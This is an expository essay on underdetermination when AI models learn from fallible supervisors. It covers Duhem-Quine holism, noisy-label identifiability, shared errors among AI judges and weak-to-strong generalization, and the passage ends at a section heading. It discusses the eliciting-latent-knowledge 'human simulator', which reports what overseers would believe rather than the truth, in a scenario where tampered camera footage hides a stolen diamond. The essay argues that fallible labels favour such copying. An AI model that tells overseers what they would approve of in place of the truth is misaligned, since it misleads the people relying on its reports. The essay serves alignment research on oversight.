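# Transient and permanent underdetermination when every label comes from a fallible supervisor

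## What does it mean for evidence to leave a question open?

Philosophers speak of underdetermination when the available evidence does not settle what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates this with a shopping bill. Someone has spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. That total rules out six oranges, but it fits both one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples. Looking in the shopping bag would settle the question, but some other questions stay open no matter what anyone looks at. This difference now matters in practice in machine learning, where many models learn from the judgments of people or other models that are sometimes wrong, and only some of those judgments can be checked later.

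### A reviewer and two rules

A reviewer reads a model's answers to questions about drug interactions and marks each one "approve" or "reject", and the model trains on the marks. If the first thousand marks are all correct, they fit both the rule "give the true answer" and the rule "give the answer the reviewer would approve", so no statistic computed from the marks can distinguish the two. The rules differ on items the reviewer would get wrong, such as a fluent answer that overlooks a rare interaction.

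The reviewer is the supervisor, the person, model or group whose judgments supply the training labels and who is sometimes wrong. The student is the model that learns from those labels, and it may be more capable than the supervisor. A label is the supervisor's judgment on one item. The ground truth is the correct answer to that item, whether or not anyone can find it out. The two rules form a tie, meaning that they give the evidence in hand the same probability but disagree on some item that matters. Since the labels fit both rules equally well, which one the student learns depends on its prior, or inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it favour one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well.

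*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, Alignment Research Center, 2021) describes a version of this case. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it predicts what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and another part, the "reporter", answers questions about the room. People label the reporter's answers only for scenes simple enough for them to be confident. Two quite different reporters would do equally well on these scenes because they would give the same answers. The "direct translator" puts the predictor's information about the room into human terms. The "human simulator" uses only the video and the actions to compute what a person would conclude from watching. If the diamond is gone but the system's plan makes the camera show it on its pedestal, the direct translator answers that it is gone and the human simulator answers that it is still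 there.

The human simulator and the direct translator have the same loss (the number that training pushes down) as long as the human labeller is right, and Christiano and colleagues call it "not obvious" which of them training would find. They add that if the labeller ever errs, the simulator reproduces the error and the translator does not, so training then favours the simulator, which is the wrong one. The student can learn from more labels what the reviewer approves, but not which approvals are mistakes, unless it assumes something about how the reviewer errs.

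Students pick up their supervisors' errors. *CHSM8* (2026), a paper on a chess model that follows instructions about playing style, describes a student that learned to describe games from a larger teacher model's descriptions. When the student trained on all the teacher's labels, it matched the teacher's 4.5% error rate. When it trained only on the 2.4 million sets of labels that contained no contradicted description, its error rate was lower. Equal error rates are weaker evidence of imitation than the same errors on the same games would be, but they are what we would expect if the student had learned to imitate the teacher.

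### Duhem: hypotheses meet the evidence in bundles

The philosophical background begins with Pierre Duhem (1861–1916), a French physicist and historian of science. Brenner (1990), in *Holism a century ago*, dates his first statement of the idea to 1894, some twelve years before the book that set it out at length, *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*. Duhem's claim was that no experiment in physics tests a hypothesis by itself. A hypothesis predicts an observation only with the help of auxiliary assumptions, that is, background beliefs about how the instruments work, what else is present, and so on. Write H for the hypothesis, A₁ to Aₙ for the auxiliary assumptions and O for the predicted observation. The prediction has the form

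(H and A₁ and … and Aₙ) implies O.

If O fails to appear, logic yields only this:

not-H or not-A₁ or … or not-Aₙ.

At least one member of the bundle is false, and the failure does not show which.

Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, applied this to an experiment that many regarded as decisive. Newton's emission theory held that light consists of tiny, very fast projectiles, and that the matter they pass through attracts and repels them. It follows from the theory that the index of refraction between two media equals the projectile's speed in the medium it enters divided by its speed in the medium it leaves. The index from air to water is greater than one, so light should travel faster in water than in air. François Arago proposed comparing the two speeds, Léon Foucault found a workable way to do it, and light turned out to travel more slowly in water. Most people concluded that the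 projectile theory was false. Duhem replied that the result counted against the whole system of assumptions from which Newton's followers had derived the ratio. The error might lie in the projectiles or in what the theory assumed about the forces that water exerts on them. He thought that physicists could have built a projectile optics that agreed with Foucault's result if they had cared enough to try.

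Even the reading of the speeds was an inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* point out that Foucault saw a greenish spot of light to the right of a whitish one. Duhem made the same point about instruments in general, writing that to report the result of an experiment is to make "an act of faith in a whole group of theories". Another of his examples shows how a hypothesis can be rescued by reinterpreting what an instrument measures. Otto Wiener had set out to refute a hypothesis of Franz Neumann's about polarised light by showing that certain bright and dark bands did not appear. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's hypothesis survives if one gives up the assumption that the mean kinetic energy of the vibration measures the light's intensity. This changes only the account of what the darkening of the photographic plate measures.

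Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to guess which part of the body is ill from symptoms that affect all of it, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

Two episodes from astronomy show that a failed prediction does little to identify which assumption is wrong. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, and the search led to Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also deviated from prediction, and astronomers again posited an unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. No such planet existed. Newton's theory was wrong this time, and there was no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general relativity. Both cases began with an orbit that disagreed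 with the calculation, and later evidence of a different kind distinguished them.

Duhem offered no rule for deciding which assumption is at fault. He trusted scientists' "good sense", and Ivanova reads him as saying that they ultimately appeal to intuition. She adds that later philosophers have proposed strategies for locating the error. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem's thesis does not imply that one could save any hypothesis by adjusting something else. That seems logically right, because showing that a set of assumptions contains an error does not show that each one could be saved.

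### Quine, and what chooses when the evidence does not

Duhem confined his argument to physics, but in 1951 the American logician W. V. O. Quine extended it to all beliefs. He described our beliefs as a single web that touches experience only at its edges. If I expect to see brick houses on Elm Street and don't, I can drop my belief about the houses, or decide that I am on another street, that I am wrong about what brick looks like, or that I am hallucinating. Quine allowed that even the laws of logic could be revised. These ideas are usually called the Duhem–Quine thesis, though the two men held different views. Gillies explains their views separately, then suggests using the joint name for a thesis that combines elements of both.

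Quine thought that people in the Elm Street case are strongly disposed to make the smallest change that restores agreement, to revise their least central beliefs first, and to prefer simple and familiar accounts. A machine-learning researcher would call that disposition a prior. The philosopher Larry Laudan thought the problem had been exaggerated. In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, he complains that writers lump together several kinds of underdetermination and then draw conclusions that do not follow. He argues that a logically possible response to the evidence need not be reasonable, and that ordinary standards of good reasoning rule out most such responses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the obvious Quinean reply that those standards are themselves part of the web of belief and open to revision like the rest.

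We do not need to settle that dispute for a student model. Laudan is surely right that rival hypotheses that fit the same labels may differ greatly in plausibility. But the labels do not contain a standard for picking the plausible one, so that standard has to come from a person or from some accident of the training procedure.

### Two kinds of underdetermination

Duhem's and Quine's writings contain two separate problems. Holist underdetermination occurs when a prediction fails and the evidence does not determine which of the assumptions behind it is false. Contrastive underdetermination occurs when the same evidence supports more than one hypothesis. Someone could solve either problem and still face the other. Duhem used light as an example. Even if Foucault had refuted beyond all doubt the theory that light consists of projectiles, it would not follow that light is a wave, because it might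 be some third thing that nobody has thought of.

A little algebra shows how rivals arise. The line y = x passes through the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). So does every curve of the form

y = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2),

whatever the number c, because the added term is zero at all three points. At x = 3 the line gives 3 and the curve gives 3 + 6c, which can be any number at all. A fourth data point fixes c, and then a longer formula of the same kind reopens the question at x = 4. Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" carries the difficulty over to everyday generalisations, since every delicious doughnut so far equally supports the claim that doughnuts are delicious until 2028 and inedible afterwards.

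Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that neural networks illustrate this unusually well. Some networks can approximate any function, given suitable parameters. So for any invented prediction, there are parameters that fit the real training data and also produce that prediction. A trained network's prediction on a new item therefore depends on its architecture as well as the data and, absent evidence to the contrary, on the training algorithm and the starting values too.

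The evidence fits "give the true answer" and "give the answer the reviewer would approve" equally well, which is a case of contrastive underdetermination. Holist underdetermination arises when the student and reviewer disagree about a particular answer and someone has to decide which of them is wrong.

### Ties that may end and ties that cannot

Claims of underdetermination also differ in how long the underdetermination is supposed to last. Lawrence Sklar, a philosopher of physics, introduced the word "transient" for the milder case in 1975. *Sklar on Methodological Conservatism* (Vogel 1992) explains that underdetermination is transient when the evidence available at a particular time cannot decide between two theories, but later evidence may. It is "radical", or what others call permanent, when no possible evidence would give a reason to prefer one theory to its competitors.

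Vogel has a homely example of the transient sort. A physicist finds noise in the signal from a measuring device. Its pattern fits fluctuations in the surrounding magnetic field, nothing else comes to mind, and so he believes that the field is the cause. Later it occurs to him that a vibrating component would produce exactly the same pattern. He could presumably find out by shielding the apparatus and seeing whether the noise persists. Sklar had defended a principle that would let him keep his original belief in the meantime, since the rival is no better supported. Vogel thinks that is wrong and that the physicist should now have no opinion either way. A trained model seldom has that option. Unless someone has trained it to abstain, it produces an answer, and on an item where the rival rules diverge its answer will match at most one of them. (Kyle Stanford, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry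 on underdetermination, argues from the history of science that transient ties keep recurring, because scientists repeatedly fail to think of the theory that will replace their own.)

The standard example of a permanent tie comes from Bas van Fraassen's book *The Scientific Image* (1980). Newton believed that the universe is at absolute rest. Suppose instead that the whole universe is drifting at a constant velocity v. Newton's second law equates the force on each body with its mass times its acceleration, and the gravitational force depends only on the distances between bodies. The drift adds vt to the position of every body at time t. This changes no accelerations, because the second derivative of vt is zero, and no distances, because every body shifts by the same amount. So Newton's theory with the universe at rest and Newton's theory with the universe drifting at any constant v make the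 same predictions about everything anyone could observe.

Kyle Stanford replies that a sensible Newtonian should say nothing about absolute velocity, since the theory itself implies that there can be no evidence about it and we lose nothing by dropping the claim. (According to the encyclopedia's notes, there is no general guarantee of finding a version of a theory without such surplus.) This reply does not work for the reviewer, because the supervisor wanted to know whether the answer about a drug interaction is true. Unlike a mistaken view of the universe's velocity, a mistaken answer could harm a patient, who may well take the two drugs together.

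### What a label is evidence of

A label is more like one of Duhem's instrument readings than a direct observation of the truth, and Scorzato accordingly lists training labels among the measurements that bring their own errors into a model. The hypothesis that an answer is correct predicts the reviewer's approval only when combined with an auxiliary assumption, roughly that the reviewer judges items of this kind correctly. If the reviewer rejects the student's answer, then either the answer or the assumption is wrong, and the rejection alone does not show which.

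*Exploring Pose-based Sign Language Translation* (2025) reports errors in the labels used to train a sign language translation model, which were captions from YouTube videos. In some clips, the model correctly read numerals and fingerspelled words that the captions had wrong or left out. Those translations count as errors when scored against the captions, and training on such captions pushes the model away from the right answer. A person could find the caption errors by watching the video, which shows the signs themselves, but not by comparing the model's output with the caption.

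Often no convenient check is available. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) describes an attempt to check whether the original safety labels of test prompts still apply after machine translation. A language model acted as judge, and some of its verdicts changed after translation. Those changes might be due to the translation, but they might equally be the judge's own errors, since it agreed with the original labels on only 88.7% of the prompts in English. The paper acknowledges that the two sources of error can't be separated without human labels. Human labels would help, but using them would require an assumption about how reliable the humans are.

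The assumption about the supervisor must cover what the judgments are about, as well as how often they are right. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers people who rate situations partly for what they lead to, while the learner takes the ratings to express what people want for its own sake. In the paper's small worked example, even a slight confusion of the two leads the learner to behaviour that the paper classes as severely misaligned. The people need not have made any mistake. The learner has misread their ratings, much as Neumann's defenders could say that Wiener misread his instrument.

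Formal guarantees still need such an assumption. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) extends a standard mathematical theory of learning from examples to learners that see only some of the many stand-ins ("proxies") for what their designers want. It examines how many proxies a learner must see to do well on the rest. The paper states that its guarantees depend on the assumptions connecting the proxies the learner has seen to those it has not.

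### Permanent relative to what?

Philosophers who call a tie permanent usually mean that it would survive all possible evidence. Such ties are scarce. Vogel remarks that it is controversial whether any exist, and the candidates he mentions are rival theories of space-time and the sceptic's suggestion that some deceiver causes all our experience. Hardly any question about an AI system's answers would qualify, because in principle someone could run the clinical trial, wait forty years for the outcome, or check a very long calculation by hand.

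The people who oversee an AI system have to decide using a limited set of evidence channels, meaning ways of obtaining observations. They have labels from one supervisor and perhaps later outcomes, experiments, or a program that checks proofs. For their purposes, a tie between hypotheses is transient if some further observation they can obtain would break it, and permanent if no observation from any available channel would. Whether a tie is permanent therefore depends on which channels are available, and a claim that it is permanent is incomplete unless it lists them.

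Suppose there are two hypotheses about a drug combination: either it is safe and the reviewer judges such cases correctly, or it is dangerous and the reviewer has a blind spot for exactly this danger. Both predict that the reviewer will always approve an answer that calls the combination safe. If the reviewer's labels are the only evidence available, the tie is permanent, and no number of additional labels can break it. If a hospital's records of what happened to patients who took both drugs are also available, the tie is transient. Only the available evidence differs between the two cases; the hypotheses and the truth about the drugs are the same.

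The narrower sense is useful for deciding what to do because it directs attention to which channel would break the tie and whether the observation would arrive before the decision that depends on it. But it also makes permanence depend partly on budgets and instruments, which change. Laudan and Jarrett Leplin made a similar point about what scientists can observe. An overseer could also call a tie permanent merely because nobody had looked hard for a way to break it. Anyone who claims that a tie is permanent should therefore explain, for each channel on the list, why both hypotheses predict the same observations from it.

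## Which ties can more labels break?

If two hypotheses each give every possible observation a probability, we can calculate whether they predict the same observations. A claim about the answers predicts no labels without an assumption about the supervisor, so each hypothesis must specify how many of the answers are right, how often the supervisor approves right answers, and how often the supervisor approves wrong ones.

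### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

The odds of a hypothesis H against a rival K are the probability of H divided by the probability of K. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for revising them after an observation:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is under H than under K. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the example of an HIV test that comes back positive for 99% of infected people and 5% of uninfected people. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.05, or 19.8, in favour of infection. If one person in ten in the patient's risk group is infected, the prior odds are 1 to 9, the posterior odds are 2.2 to 1, and the probability of infection is 69%. If only one in a thousand is infected, the probability after a positive result is about 2%.

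If both patients are in fact infected, further independent tests would push both probabilities towards 1. The starting odds matter less as evidence accumulates, as long as the true hypothesis did not start with a probability too close to zero. But this depends on the ratio differing from 1. If a test came back positive equally often for infected and uninfected people, each result would multiply the odds by 1, so no number of tests would change them.

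A tie between two hypotheses is permanent, relative to a list of evidence channels, if every observation those channels could produce is equally probable under both. It is transient if at least one of those observations is more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. An overseer can apply this test before collecting any labels.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if different values of its unknown quantities always give the observations different probabilities. In *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling*, Romeijn and Williamson (2018) call a lack of identifiability a form of underdetermination. They point out that all Bayesian estimates depend somewhat on the prior, but in an unidentifiable model more data never removes this dependence. They don't consider this underdetermination radical, because a different experiment may still distinguish the hypotheses.

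### Two accounts of one reviewer

Suppose that the reviewer of drug-interaction answers approves 40% of the answers in some class. Here are two accounts of what is going on.

- Account A: one third of the answers are right. The reviewer approves 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones.
- Account B: two thirds of the answers are right. The reviewer approves 60% of the right ones and none of the wrong ones.

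The difference matters to anyone who relies on the approvals. Under A an approved answer is right two times in three, and under B it is always right. But the probability that the reviewer approves a randomly chosen answer is

A: (1/3)(0.8) + (2/3)(0.2) = 0.40

B: (2/3)(0.6) + (1/3)(0) = 0.40.

If the reviewer labels ten thousand answers once each, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 whatever the labels turn out to be.

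Now let a second reviewer with the same habits label the same answers. Assume that the two are independent given the truth, meaning that once we know whether an answer is right, one reviewer's verdict gives no further information about the other's. The probability that both approve is

A: (1/3)(0.8)² + (2/3)(0.2)² = 0.24

B: (2/3)(0.6)² + (1/3)(0)² = 0.24.

The other combinations match too: exactly one reviewer approves with probability 0.32 under both accounts, and neither does with probability 0.44. So doubling the number of labels has not helped at all. With a third reviewer of the same kind, the probability that all three approve is

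A: (1/3)(0.8)³ + (2/3)(0.2)³ = 0.176

B: (2/3)(0.6)³ + (1/3)(0)³ = 0.144,

and the tie breaks.

| Approvals out of three | Probability under A | Probability under B | Likelihood ratio, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.176 | 0.144 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.192 | 0.288 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 0.192 | 1.50 |
| 0 | 0.344 | 0.376 | 0.91 |

The tie breaks slowly because these ratios are all close to 1. If one of the accounts is true, it takes on average about 106 answers with three labels each, or 318 labels, to reach odds of 100 to 1 in its favour. Collecting one label on each of 318 different answers would leave the odds unchanged.

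Asking one reviewer three times would help only if their errors varied between attempts. A reviewer who has never heard of an interaction will miss it every time.

### Why three

The three unknowns in each account are the share of right answers, the approval rate for right answers and the approval rate for wrong ones. One label per answer yields one measurable frequency, which can't determine three unknowns. A second label adds only the frequency of joint approval, because its own approval rate is the same as the first label's. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces a proof that relies on this point to show that two informative labels are too few. A third label adds the frequency with which all three approve, which gives as many equations as unknowns.

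Romeijn and Williamson do a similar count for a psychological model in which a hidden state, depression, affects two observable ones, fear and loathing. Depression corresponds to the true label, and fear and loathing correspond to the labels from two reviewers with different error rates. The model has five unknowns, but the data give only three independent frequencies, so infinitely many settings fit any data equally well. Adding a third observable with its own two error rates would give seven unknowns and seven frequencies.

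Counting equations is only a rough guide to whether they have a unique solution. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) gives the general result for reviewers with shared habits. If each item belongs to one of C classes, the problem is identifiable if and only if every item has at least 2C − 1 labels. For right and wrong answers C is 2, which gives the three labels of the example. The theorem assumes that all the labels on an item are independent draws from one distribution, which depends on the item's true class. Even with enough labels, the answer is unique only up to swapping the names of the classes.

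With a single label per item, accounts that fit the labels equally well can differ widely. In a three-class example from Nguyen and colleagues, the classes receive 25%, 45% and 30% of the labels. Those proportions fit true shares of about 18%, 59% and 23% with one set of error rates, and about 13%, 70% and 17% with another.

The requirement becomes impractical when there are many classes. WebVision, a set of images in 1,000 categories, would need 1,998 more labels per image than it has. Nguyen and colleagues instead generate extra labels for an image from the labels of similar images, and their method does about as well on standard tests as many leading ones. But the generated labels are derived from existing ones, so they can replace labels from additional reviewers only if similar images get similar labels, which is a hypothesis in the paper.

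Another well-known result needs only three labels, however many classes there are, provided they come from informative annotators who are independent given the true class. It concerns the Dawid–Skene model, from the late 1970s, which gives each annotator a separate table of error rates with the probability of each label for each true class. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) describes the model as a milestone because it replaced simple majority voting, which implicitly assumes that all annotators are independent and equally reliable.

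With two classes, an annotator is informative if they only approve right and wrong answers at different rates. With more classes, the annotator's pattern of answers on one class must not be a blend of their patterns on other classes. Nguyen and colleagues object that this condition gets harder to satisfy as the number of classes grows, and that it is unclear what it requires of an actual annotator. The objection seems fair, but the two results do not conflict. With fewer than 2C − 1 labels, some pairs of accounts tie, and requiring annotators to be informative excludes the accounts that cause these ties.

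The three labels can answer different questions. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) considers items labeled on several questions, and proves that labels on two other questions can replace the second and third annotators if those two labels are independent of each other given the true answer to the question of interest.

Pairs of labels can also be enough when there are many annotators and some are unusually reliable. Pair frequencies take far less data to estimate than triple frequencies. Ibrahim and Fu (2021), in *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, prove that pairs are enough for groups with a "class specialist" for every class, someone who rarely puts items from other classes into that one. Neither account of our reviewers meets this condition. Under B, reviewers approve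 only right answers, as the condition requires, but they may reject both right and wrong ones.

### Can the features of the items make up for missing labels?

Many training sets have only one label per item, but a learner can compare labels across items and detect that reviewers approve some kinds of answer more than others. This pattern may not supply the missing information.

Write r for the approval rate of right answers and w for that of wrong ones, and assume that these rates are the same for every kind of answer. If reviewers approve a fraction q of the answers about some family of drugs, then the share of those answers that are right is

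(q − w)/(r − w).

This exceeds one half when q is above the midpoint of r and w, which is 0.5 under A and 0.3 under B. For any family with an approval rate q between 0.3 and 0.5, the best guess is that an answer is wrong under A and right under B, so learning q exactly doesn't tell a student which guess to make.

Bakshi and Maity (2023), in *Bayes Classifier Cannot Be Learned from Noisy Responses with Unknown Noise Rates*, prove that this difficulty is almost universal. The Bayes classifier, which is the best possible one because it always picks the most probable true class, is undetermined unless there are exactly two classes and each makes up exactly half of the items. This holds even when the learner knows the true share of each class, and when errors do not depend on the item and are not too frequent (with two classes, the two error rates must add up to less than 1).

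The reviewer example shows why one half is special. If half the answers are right and the overall approval rate is 0.4, then r/2 + w/2 = 0.4, so the midpoint of r and w is 0.4 whatever their individual values. If one third are right, then r/3 + 2w/3 = 0.4, and the midpoint depends on their individual values. It is 0.5 when r = 0.8 and w = 0.2, and 0.45 when r = 0.6 and w = 0.3. A family of answers with an approval rate of 48% is then 47% right in the first case and 60% right in the second.

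In a simulation by Bakshi and Maity, a method that reweights the noisy labels matched a classifier trained on the true ones, given 2,500 examples and classes of equal size. When one class made up 35% of the items, a gap remained even with large samples. They add that nobody can verify from noisy labels alone that the classes are equal. I expect few sets of answers to split exactly in half, so in practice somebody has to find out the error rates another way.

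Features are more useful when each item has two labels. In *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, Hanada and Futami (2026) study how to check a model's stated probabilities when every label is unreliable. They confirm that one annotator, or two with no further information, is generally not enough. But two are enough if the items fall into two groups with different shares of positive cases, an idea that goes back to Hui and Walter's 1980 work on pairs of imperfect tests.

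Suppose that half the drug answers concern common drugs and have an approval rate of 50%, while the other half concern rare drugs and have an approval rate of 30%. Under A, both reviewers approve 34% of the answers in the common group and 14% in the rare group. Under B, the figures are 30% and 18%. Both accounts give an average of 24% across the two groups, so they can't be told apart until the answers are divided by group.

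But the calculation requires the reviewers to have the same error rates in both groups. If they are worse at judging rare drugs, as they well might be, the extra group adds new unknowns. Hanada and Futami state the assumption of equal error rates explicitly, and note that without some correction of this sort, neither a larger sample nor a majority vote removes the bias in general.

### The mirror image

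Three labels per answer can separate A from B. They cannot separate A from its mirror image, in which two thirds of the answers are right and the reviewers approve 20% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. The probability that n independent reviewers all approve is

A: (1/3)(0.8)ⁿ + (2/3)(0.2)ⁿ

Mirror image of A: (2/3)(0.2)ⁿ + (1/3)(0.8)ⁿ.

These are the same two terms in a different order, so they are equal for every n. The same is true of every other combination of approvals and rejections, because we have only swapped the names "right" and "wrong". The theorem of Nguyen and colleagues includes this qualification, but they say the swap is of no concern in practice because one can impose a suitable constraint. That is true for the mathematics, but for someone deciding whether to take two drugs together, all the information about which answers are safe comes from the constraint.

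The usual constraint is that the supervisor is better than chance, meaning it approves right answers more often than wrong ones. Hanada and Futami call this "label orientation" and note that one can impose it on a single annotator. The other annotators' orientations then follow from whether their labels tend to agree with that annotator's.

The assumption is safe enough for a qualified reviewer judging drug answers in general, but less safe for narrow classes of answer. If official advice on a drug interaction changed last year and most reviewers learned the old advice, they will approve the outdated answer and reject the correct one. In that class the mirror image is true, and the assumption wrongly rules it out.

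### An error that every supervisor shares

The other tie that no number of labels can break does not require any reviewer to be worse than chance. Suppose the reviewers all judge answers by the same reference list of interactions, and one third of the answers agree with it. Each reviewer approves 80% of those and 20% of the rest, and their errors are independent. The probability that n reviewers all approve is (1/3)(0.8)ⁿ + (2/3)(0.2)ⁿ, the same as under A.

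If the list is correct, this is account A. Now suppose that a quarter of the answers that agree with the list are wrong because it is out of date, and that every answer that disagrees with it is also wrong. Then a quarter of all the answers are right, instead of a third. The labels have the same probability as before for any number of reviewers, because the reviewers still respond to the list in the same way. The reviewers also still do better than chance, approving 80% of right answers and about 27% of wrong ones.

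The reviewers' labels are not independent given the truth, because all the reviewers are likely to approve a wrong answer that agrees with the list. A statistician who fits the Dawid–Skene model to these labels will recover a hidden variable that explains the reviewers' agreement very well. But that variable is agreement with the list, and the statistician cannot tell from the labels whether it is also the truth.

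An overseer can reasonably give a far-fetched rival hypothesis a low prior, and the outdated list may seem to be one. But how likely supervisors are to share errors is an empirical question, and there are measurements for AI judges.

### How often AI judges err together

Developers often have several language models vote on which of two responses is better, and treat agreement as a sign that the verdict is correct. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. On 1,000 pairs of sentences, each model judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority verdict of 100 human annotators.

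The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391, where 0 would mean no linear association and 1 would mean that they erred on exactly the same items. A standard formula turns this into an effective number of independent votes. For n judges whose errors have average correlation ρ it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which for nine judges comes to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. As n grows the expression approaches 1/ρ, about 2.6 here, so adding any number of similar judges would not bring the panel to three.

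All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. They were unanimous on 319 items and correct on 90.9% of those, so on 29 items all nine agreed on the same wrong answer. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge and roughly 94% for a simulated panel with the same error rates and independent votes. Differences in item difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the real and simulated panels. Kohli also tried weighting the judges by accuracy and fitting the Dawid–Skene model. Across four datasets, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers.

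The sample was chosen to include many items on which people disagreed, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been defensible readings that the human majority did not share. This could exaggerate the correlation, but it probably doesn't explain all of it, because Kohli found much the same effective number, 2.0, on a different task in which the judges chose the better of two responses.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that the stronger models it tested made less independent mistakes than the weaker ones. Ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompt styles each, had an average error correlation of 0.21, equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. Three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right on 91–93% of 400 test pairs. Their error correlation was 0.56, equivalent to about 1.4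 independent votes, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The study does not identify the cause, but adjusting for how difficult each item was for the open models left the average correlation among the frontier models almost unchanged on this test.

Mixing strong and weak judges made their errors more independent. The correlation between a frontier judge's errors and an open model's was only 0.07, and adding five open judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Hossain and colleagues warn against using the effective number of votes to predict accuracy. They also show that when a small group of judges shares a weakness, the average measured correlation may fall even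 as majority decisions become less reliable.

Some methods try to model the shared causes directly. *CARE* (2026) drops the assumption of independence and includes hidden factors that influence all the judges, such as a liking for long or formal answers. This describes the votes more realistically, but someone still has to decide which hidden factor is correctness and which is length, because the votes don't record what caused them. The cause of an error also matters for automatic checkers, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) separates random errors from those that depend on some property of the response.

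Kohli and Hossain and colleagues could measure shared error only because they had reference answers from outside the panel. An overseer who has only the votes cannot tell how much of the panel's agreement is shared error.

### Ten answers with known truth

Suppose that someone picks ten of the drug answers at random and establishes, without relying on the reviewers, which of them are right. Practitioners call such items "gold". Under B an answer is right with probability 2/3, and under A with probability 1/3. Each right answer therefore doubles the odds of B against A, and each wrong answer halves them. If seven of the ten turn out right, the likelihood ratio is

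2⁷ / 2³ = 16

in favour of B. Someone who began with even odds should now give B a probability of 94%, whereas ten thousand single labels would have left them at 50%.

Comparing the gold answers with the reviewers' labels gives still more information. Under B the reviewers never approve a wrong answer, so one approved answer that turns out wrong refutes B, regardless of how the other nine turn out. The same comparison can break the ties that no number of labels could. Two thirds of approved answers are right under A, but only a third are right under its mirror image. If the reference list is out of date, about one in four of the gold answers that agree with it will turn out wrong.

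Labels can reduce the amount of ground-truth data needed, but sometimes by no more than half. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that this limit holds for any statistical correction when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

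## What breaks the tie when a student outdoes its supervisor?

Some students trained only on fallible labels become more accurate than their supervisor. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI made this well known in 2023 with an experiment meant to model people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They had a small language model label examples, then fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on those labels alone. Although training pushed the larger model to reproduce the smaller one's answers, including its mistakes, the larger model consistently did better, a result they called weak-to-strong generalization. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) describes one case in which a model at about the level of GPT-4 learned from one at about the level of GPT-2 and recovered a substantial fraction of the gap between them.

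Burns and colleagues measured that fraction as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

The ceiling is the accuracy that the larger model reaches when it trains on true answers.

Results since then vary widely. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B on the smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The student got 75.2% of the test problems right, which recovered only 7% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling (their figures imply about 74.8% and 80.4%). They attribute this to the student's tendency to fit wrong labels. When they had the supervisor answer each problem ten times and kept only the problems it answered consistently, the student reached 80.3%, or 99% of the gap. The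 filter works because the supervisor's consistent answers are more often right, so it would miss an error that the supervisor makes all ten times. Strict filtering also removes many of the hard problems, so Shi and colleagues had the improved student answer the discarded problems and retrained the original model on both sets. The retrained model reached 81.5%, slightly above the ceiling.

Every accuracy in the PGR formula is measured against true answers. Researchers can compute PGR in an experiment, but an overseer who has only the supervisor's labels cannot.

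### Why the labels favour copying

As Christiano and colleagues pointed out, a supervisor's errors favour the rule of copying the supervisor over that of answering correctly. Suppose a student allows a 10% chance that any label departs from the rule it is learning. When the supervisor is right, both rules give the label a probability of 0.9. When the supervisor is wrong, copying gives the label a probability of 0.9 and answering correctly gives it 0.1, so each wrong label multiplies the odds of copying by 9. A hundred labels with ten errors favour copying by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, to one, and more labels from the same supervisor increase the ratio.

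A student that outdoes its supervisor has to overcome the evidence in its training data. Its prior may favour the truth by a larger factor than the labels favour the supervisor's mistakes, or it may be unable to represent those mistakes. It may see too few labels to learn them, or stop training too soon. Theories of weak-to-strong generalization differ mainly in which of these they assume.

### Two keywords and two students

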